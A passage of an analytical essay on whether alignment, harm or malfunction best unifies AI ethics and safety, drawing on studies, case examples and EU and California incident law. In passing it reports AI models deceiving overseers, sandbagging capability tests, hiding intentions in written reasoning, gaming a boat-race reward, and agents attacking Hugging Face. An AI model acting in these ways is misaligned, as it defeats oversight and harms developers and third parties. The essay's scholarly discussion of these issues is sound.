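| Social judiciousness | Systems as people actually use them | An outside standard, such as social justice |
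| Takeover avoidance | What a very powerful future AI tries to bring about | Goals that don't involve taking control |

Under task reliability, a system is misaligned if its output falls short of the best possible in any way. A chess program that misses one good move would be misaligned. Social judiciousness concerns systems that create or worsen undesirable social trends, even if they work as their makers want.

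Jha and colleagues also separate harms of incompetence, where a system is bad at some task, from harms of misdirected competence, where a system is good at something harmful. The two can call for opposite responses. Someone worried about misinformation will want language models to make fewer things up, while someone worried about a takeover may object to work that makes models more competent, unless it comes with other safeguards. This is because a model that understands its situation better might be better at deceiving its overseers or at deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

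Their other examples involve systems that do what developers asked. A recommender that maximises clicks may succeed at task reliability but fail at social judiciousness if it addicts users or divides them politically. Developers might train a model to write out reasoning that looks acceptable, which improves what they can measure but may teach the model to hide its intentions. They also point out that an auditor asked to check a model's "alignment" could test for demographic bias or for the ability to copy itself without permission, and that passing one test is little evidence that the model would pass the other.

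These conflicts are plausible, but Jha and colleagues mostly argue that they could happen rather than measuring how often they do. They propose measuring, for example, whether reducing false answers also increases abilities useful for deception. They agree that some work can serve several aims at once. For example, filtering harmful material out of training data might reduce both social harm and the risk of a takeover without making the model much less useful.

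They conclude that no single ideal can unify aims that sometimes conflict, but this goes too far. A drug can lower a patient's blood pressure and damage the kidneys, and a doctor can still treat both as matters of health. The doctor needs a way to weigh one effect against the other. The word "alignment" doesn't provide such a weighting, so it could unify these aims only if people agreed how much misinformation to accept for a given reduction in the risk of a takeover.

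The line between incompetence and misdirected competence can also depend on how we describe the task. Jha and colleagues treat predictive policing as a harm of incompetence, because models learn biased associations or are given tasks that are practically impossible. That is fair if the task is to predict crime, but if it is to predict arrests, as in the two invented districts, the software may already be doing the wrong task accurately. An engineer who saw the problem as incompetence might then spend years improving the software's predictions without correcting the task.

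### Who is responsible for a misaligned system?

Calling the car in the Tempe crash "misaligned" would leave out the managers, who had removed the second operator and seldom watched the camera recordings. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) raise this kind of objection in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Citing Gebru and Torres, they write that the field's technical focus and its portrayal of misaligned AI as a threat to human survival help companies that build and use AI evade accountability. They also draw on Raji and Dobbe's objection to treating accidents as surprises.

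Their own study of 94 research papers on value alignment found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute for values, and 91% didn't refer to any specific group whose values an AI should follow. If developers don't specify whose values they mean, nobody can check whether their AI follows them.

The percentages are less precise than they look. On whether a paper defined value, pairs of annotators agreed 75% of the time. But if two people each answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers, they would agree in

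$$0.79^2 + 0.21^2 \approx 0.67$$

or 67% of cases. The average kappa was only 0.22. Smart and colleagues also started from four highly cited papers, mainly on training with human feedback, and added papers that cited them. The results therefore describe that line of research better than work such as LaCroix's, which is largely about whose values count.

They also give an example of how the term can mislead buyers. The European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives. They say the Parliament relied on the company's claim, which nobody had independently evaluated, that its training method makes the models value-aligned. A claim that the models answered a certain share of archive questions correctly would have been easier to check.

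Supporters of the concept have a good reply, because several of them put responsibility on people. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that designers bear some responsibility for what they make, since technology changes which choices are open to others. LaCroix asks who chose a system's objective, who had no say in it, who can inspect the system and who can challenge its use. Großmann, a critic of the concept, also insists that delegating an action to AI shouldn't erase anyone's responsibility for it. The comparison with contracts supports the same view. A worker who breaks a vase can pay for it, but a robot can't, so a person or a company has to.

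The objection therefore applies more to careless use of the term than to the concept. But the replies work because they add questions about people and institutions. In the Dutch affair, LaCroix's questions lead an investigator to the parliament that passed the law, the tax office that applied it and the court that upheld a strict reading of it. An investigator who asked only whether the risk model was misaligned could miss these institutions.

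### The cases under three readings

The term gives different results depending on whose intentions or interests we compare a system with. The table applies three readings to the six recurring cases and to the robot that crushed the crisps:

| Case | Did it depart from the developer's intention? | From the deployer's aim? | From the interests of those affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care risk score | No, if the developer meant to predict cost | Yes, if the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients; no, if it wanted savings | Yes |
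| Face analysis | Yes | Yes, for a buyer who wanted correct labels | Yes |
| Self-driving test in Tempe | Yes | Yes; Uber was also the developer | Yes |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Largely no | Largely no; the tax office wanted to be strict | Yes |
| Boat race | Yes | There was no separate deployer | No; it harmed nobody |
| AI agents of July 2026 | Yes | Yes; OpenAI was also running the tests | Yes, those of Hugging Face |
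| Robot and crisps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither the developer's intention nor the deployer's aim is the right standard for the Dutch affair, and the developer's intention may also be wrong for the health-care score. The interests of those affected cover every case except the boat, which we could include by counting the researchers, who had an interest in an agent that finished the race. But this reading then also covers the crushed crisps and any worn brake that injures a passenger.

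Excluding failures of capability, as Dung does, would remove the worn brake. It would also remove the crisps if the robot couldn't grip gently, though not if it could and its objective gave it no reason to. But it would also remove the face products, which most likely needed better data, and most of what went wrong with the software in Tempe. The health-care score, the boat and the agents remain under at least one reading, because greater skill at the same goal wouldn't have corrected their behaviour. The Dutch affair remains only if we judge it by the families' interests.

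## Could harm or malfunction be the better common concept?

Before we can call a system misaligned, we have to settle whose intentions or interests count. Harm and malfunction seem to need less agreement. A pedestrian hit by a car and a patient wrongly passed over for care have both suffered harm, whatever anyone intended, and software that can't predict where people will walk isn't working properly. The choice matters in practice because funders, legislators and governments use these concepts to decide which problems belong together.

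### AI safety as the prevention of harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for harm as the common concept. Under their proposed Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This covers work on biased risk scores as fully as work on AI that might help terrorists make a weapon.

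Many safety researchers would accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these researchers often work with a different one. They distinguish a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are using, from its operative concept, which determines how they actually apply the word. A landlord might define a "quiet tenant" as anyone who makes little noise, yet turn down every applicant with children. The landlord's operative concept is then a tenant without children. Similarly, people who define AI safety as preventing harm may treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal to it.

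Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method called conceptual engineering, which means working out which concept it would be best to have. They want a concept of AI safety that explains what unites the research that clearly belongs to the field, and that helps to reduce harm from AI. A definition can reduce harm indirectly, by influencing which projects get funded and which experts politicians consult.

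They compare the Safety Conception with two narrower ones. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. They object that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that its methods apply to small and large harms alike. For example, a language model's hate speech and its instructions for making bombs both come from the text it learned from. They also worry about gatekeeping. If two teams ran similar experiments, only the team that linked its results to future systems would count as doing safety research. A company could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

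The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, defined by its methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this would exclude philosophical work on whether capable agents would have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them. The second example is weaker, because Nancy Leveson's account of system safety includes regulators and managers among a system's controllers, so a licensing rule would fit easily.

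### Would a wider field prevent more harm?

To show that their concept would reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. One ranks projects only by how much harm it expects them to prevent. The other two do the same after setting some projects aside, either because they don't concern future catastrophes or because they don't use engineering methods. Write $S$ for the full set of projects, $S'$ for a smaller set within it, and $h(x)$ for the harm that project $x$ would prevent. Then

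$$\max_{x \in S} h(x) \ge \max_{x \in S'} h(x)$$

Adding options never makes the best option worse, but funders have to estimate $h$, and specialists may do that better.

In an invented example, a specialist panel chooses between two projects in its own field that would prevent 10 and 4 units of harm. It picks the better one 80% of the time, so it prevents 8.8 units on average. A mixed panel can also choose a project from another field that would prevent 11 units. If it picks that project 60% of the time and the 4-unit project otherwise, it prevents only 8.2 units on average, even though its options included the best project. Whether real panels behave like this is an empirical question that can't be settled by arguing about concepts.

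Some people worry that a field open to every kind of harm would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and that funders should still put it first if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm, but their definition doesn't depend on that suspicion.

Their concept is broad but does not cover every ethical question about AI. They leave out work on who may legitimately hold power and on justice for people whom a system has already harmed. They also note that safety research usually assumes that an outcome is harmful and that somebody can measure it. The argument between Northpointe and ProPublica over COMPAS would therefore lie partly outside the field, because the two organizations disagreed about which pattern of errors was unfair.

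### Lists of harms, and what they leave out

The most serious objection to harm as a common concept is that knowing a system did harm doesn't help an engineer find the cause or choose a repair. The health-care risk score and the benefits office's model both did harm, but the risk score needed a new prediction target and the benefits model needed new training data.

This is a stronger objection to using harm to diagnose failures than to using it to define a field. A fire service exists to reduce the damage from fires, even though that purpose doesn't help anyone work out whether a particular fire started in the wiring or the kitchen.

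Researchers have tried to make the concept more useful by dividing it up. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, list 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from conversation with systems that seem human
- automation, unequal access and environmental damage

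They mark each risk as observed or anticipated, and they leave out risks that depend on superintelligence or on abilities several years away. *The AI risk repository* used a later version of the list as the starting point for its domain taxonomy, partly because other researchers cited it so often. This helps explain why discrimination has its own class in that taxonomy.

Weidinger and colleagues discuss the causes of risks, which they call points of origin, but warn that a risk's origin is an imperfect guide to its remedy. For example, models leak private data because the data were in the training text. Developers can remove the data before training, but they can also change the training method or restrict who uses the model. Reducing one harm may also increase another. Measures against toxic language, for instance, can make a model work less well for some social groups.

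Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, cover algorithms more generally. They collected 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, coded the harms described in them, and grouped these into five types. The last column applies their types to cases from earlier sections:

| Type of harm | What happens | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system repeats unjust beliefs about social groups | Face products with only two gender labels |
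| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities or resources | The health-care risk score |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | Face products that misclassified darker-skinned women |
| Interpersonal | Technology damages relations between people | The police officer who tracked a woman with a licence-plate reader |
| Social system | A system increases inequality or instability in society | Arrest forecasts that send ever more patrols to one district |

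The face products appear twice in the table. Such overlap is common. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of their sources. The fatal crash in Tempe has no obvious place in the table, because the five types mainly describe how systems affect social groups and relations between people.

Shelby and colleagues accept that taxonomies of failure help people examine how a particular technology might break, but object that they often do little to help anyone anticipate who will be harmed. In the benefits case, for instance, no technical label would have prompted anyone to compare errors for men and women.

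### Systems that don't work

The concept of malfunction brings us closer to causes. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) offers an early version, generalising from a list of past failures that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". It predicts, for example, that software for screening job applicants will be biased and therefore select people who perform poorly. On this view, bias is a defect in the product, and both the employer and the rejected applicants have reason to complain about it.

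Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, develop this into an argument about policy. Many AI systems don't work at all, they write, but debates about AI ethics usually assume that they do and then ask whether they are fair or safe. Michigan's MiDAS software, for example, falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy before the state cleared him two years later.

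Raji and colleagues started from more than 800 records in the AIAAIC repository and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No available data could support the prediction | Software that claimed to detect criminality from a person's face |
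| Engineering failure | Developers design, build or protect the system badly | Idaho's formula for disability support, built after staff threw out two thirds of the records as faulty |
| Failure after deployment | The system meets conditions, attacks or uses that it can't handle | A Google search model that presented things not to do during a seizure as things to do |
| Communication failure | Somebody misstates what the system can do | ScaleFactor, a company that sold "AI" accounting mostly done by human accountants |

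Because the study included only harms that came from failures, it can't show what share of harmful systems don't work. It is better evidence that systems fail in many ways, some of which have little to do with the model. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition software with its default setting and got false matches between 28 members of the US Congress and a database of police photographs. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence of 95% or 99%, but its own marketing had used 80% or 85%. Better instructions might have prevented many of the false matches without changing the software.

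This approach is appealing partly for legal reasons. Regulators have to weigh a product's benefits against its harms, and a product that doesn't work has few benefits. Raji and colleagues point out that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Buyers can also rely on warranties. Discrimination cases become easier too, because a company that defends a hiring test usually has to show that the test predicts something relevant to the job. Product liability law was less promising when they wrote, because no US court had ever used it to hold a company liable for defective software.

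### Systems that work as designed

To say that a system doesn't work, we need to know what it is for. Raji and colleagues find fault with three definitions of functionality. "Fit for its intended use" fails when the intended use is impossible. "Does what the seller promised" fails when the seller promised too little to solve the problem. "Meets the expectations of everyone concerned" covers every ethical complaint, not only malfunctions. So they settle for a list of ways products fail.

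The same difficulty arises with the health-care risk score, which they include among their dysfunctional systems, though it worked as a predictor of cost and failed only as a measure of need. EU law has a similar ambiguity. The AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider sets in documents such as instructions and sales materials. Under this definition, the same score would perform well if the provider marketed it as a way to predict spending, but badly if the provider marketed it as a way to find the sickest patients.

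In another of their cases, it is hard to separate malfunction from a choice of values. After the BBC exposed cheating in English tests taken by foreign students in Britain, the testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for somebody else. It labelled 58% of 58,459 tests invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%, which would mean about 340 to 10,200 wrong results if those rates apply to the tests labelled invalid. Raji and colleagues classify this as a design failure, because the system put catching cheats ahead of protecting honest students, though they can't be sure that anybody tuned the model that way. If the government was willing to accept many false accusations in order to catch more cheats, the system may have done roughly what it wanted.

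Some discriminatory systems work exactly as designed. If the landlord who refused applicants of a certain ethnic origin bought software to do the same, and it rejected every one of them, the software would have no technical fault. In the less extreme case of the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, officials applied a harsh repayment rule as they understood it. It would be wrong to call this a malfunction, because the tax office was doing what it was trying to do.

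Misspecified objectives also fit awkwardly. In 2022 Raji and colleagues thought it premature to worry about them, because the worry assumes the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated objective. But a wrong objective can do damage if a system is good at achieving that one objective, as the risk score was, even if other systems don't work at all. Their view is also out of date, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were highly capable.

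### What counts as an incident in law

Legislators have already had to choose between these concepts. The EU's AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
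- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A fatal crash and an unlawfully discriminatory refusal of benefits therefore belong to the same legal category. The words "incident or" also mean that the system needn't have broken down. Under another article, authorities can even demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

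However, the definition covers unequal treatment only if it breaches a legal obligation, whereas it covers a death whether or not anybody broke a law. If no EU rule prohibited a gap in error rates like the one in COMPAS, that gap wouldn't be a serious incident, however many people it affected.

Most of the reporting duties that use this definition have yet to begin. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that the main duty falls on providers of high-risk systems. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, but amendments postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.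 As of December 2026, the provider of a biased hiring tool therefore most likely has no duty to report it under the Act. A separate chapter, which has applied since August 2025, does require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

California made a narrower choice. Its law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds:

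- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

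A catastrophic risk here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition doesn't include discrimination, however widespread. California covers that in other rules, such as employment regulations that have applied to automated decisions since October 2025.

The table applies the wording of both definitions to the six recurring cases, ignoring where and when they happened:

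| Case | Serious incident (EU) | Critical safety incident (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Health-care risk score | Yes, if it breached equality law or seriously damaged a patient's health | No |
| Face analysis | Only if its errors led to one of the listed outcomes | No |
| Self-driving test in Tempe | Yes, because a person died | No |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, because the use of nationality broke data protection law | No |
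| Boat race | No | No |
| AI agents of July 2026 | Only if the attack led to one of the listed outcomes | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |

California's definition excludes the first five cases because none involved a model anywhere near the size threshold. But it can count a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident before anybody is hurt, whereas the EU's definition requires one of the listed outcomes. A law based purely on harm would miss such warnings, much as the AI Incident Database misses some of the behaviour in METR's catalogue.

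### How far apart are the researchers?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study bias and those who study catastrophe to publish in the same venues, and they want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. A study by Roytburg and Miller suggests this would be a large change. In it, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and only 9.5% of the 6,442 papers used the vocabulary of both fields.

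Roytburg and Miller also traced chains of co-authors. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, and Ben has written one with Chloe, then Ana can reach Chloe in two steps. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% could reach each other within five steps. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same authors, the figure was 21.5%. So the two groups are moderately less connected than would be expected by chance.

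Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics, and they take this as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration arises because research networks depend on a few prolific authors, whatever the subject. Removing the 100 best-connected authors left the remaining top 1% on none of the chains, in both the real and the shuffled network.

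Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads or cites whom, so the study measures how rarely people work together but not how much harm this does. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the division carries over into policy, and write that landmark international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias. That is unfair to the report they cite, the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which covered bias, but it fits the narrower 2026 edition better.

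Britain offers a clearer example of a definition changing what an institution does, or at least what it says it will do. When the government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change. If so, the new name mostly made an existing priority official, but the exclusion still matters to anyone who had expected the institute to test new models for discrimination.

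### The case for keeping the fields apart

Roytburg and Miller report two complaints that supporters of separate fields can use. Critics of AI safety argue that attention to unlikely disasters draws money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. Critics of AI ethics argue that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to act on. Roytburg and Miller think the two fields complement each other. But a researcher who accepts the first complaint might well prefer a separate budget for work on discrimination, fearing that a merged field would spend most of its money on catastrophes.

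The work also takes different skills. Investigators in Tempe reconstructed 5.6 seconds of sensor data, while the researchers who found the bias in the health-care score compared the medical records of nearly 50,000 patients. Officials who test whether a model can help build a weapon may need secret information, but an audit of a hiring tool benefits from being public. A single body responsible for all this work might do much of it badly, like the mixed panel in the invented example.

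Dividing the work between organisations also has drawbacks. An institute that tests a new model for hacking abilities before release already has access to it. With little extra effort, it could also test for bias by giving the model several thousand résumés with randomly assigned names, as researchers have done with earlier models. If bias is outside its remit, another body has to negotiate its own access or wait until the public is using the model. Information can also be slow to reach the organisation that needs it, as when Britain's data regulator learned late about racial bias in police face recognition.

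The AI Act puts reports of deaths and of breached rights under one definition, but equality bodies and other rights authorities keep their own role. They can obtain a high-risk system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the documents don't show whether the law was broken, they can ask that authority to organise a technical test. If the authority itself finds a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform the rights bodies and cooperate with them. Some reports, including those about systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, will go to the European Commission's AI Office instead, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Because the high-risk rules have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, nobody can yet judge how well these bodies will work together.
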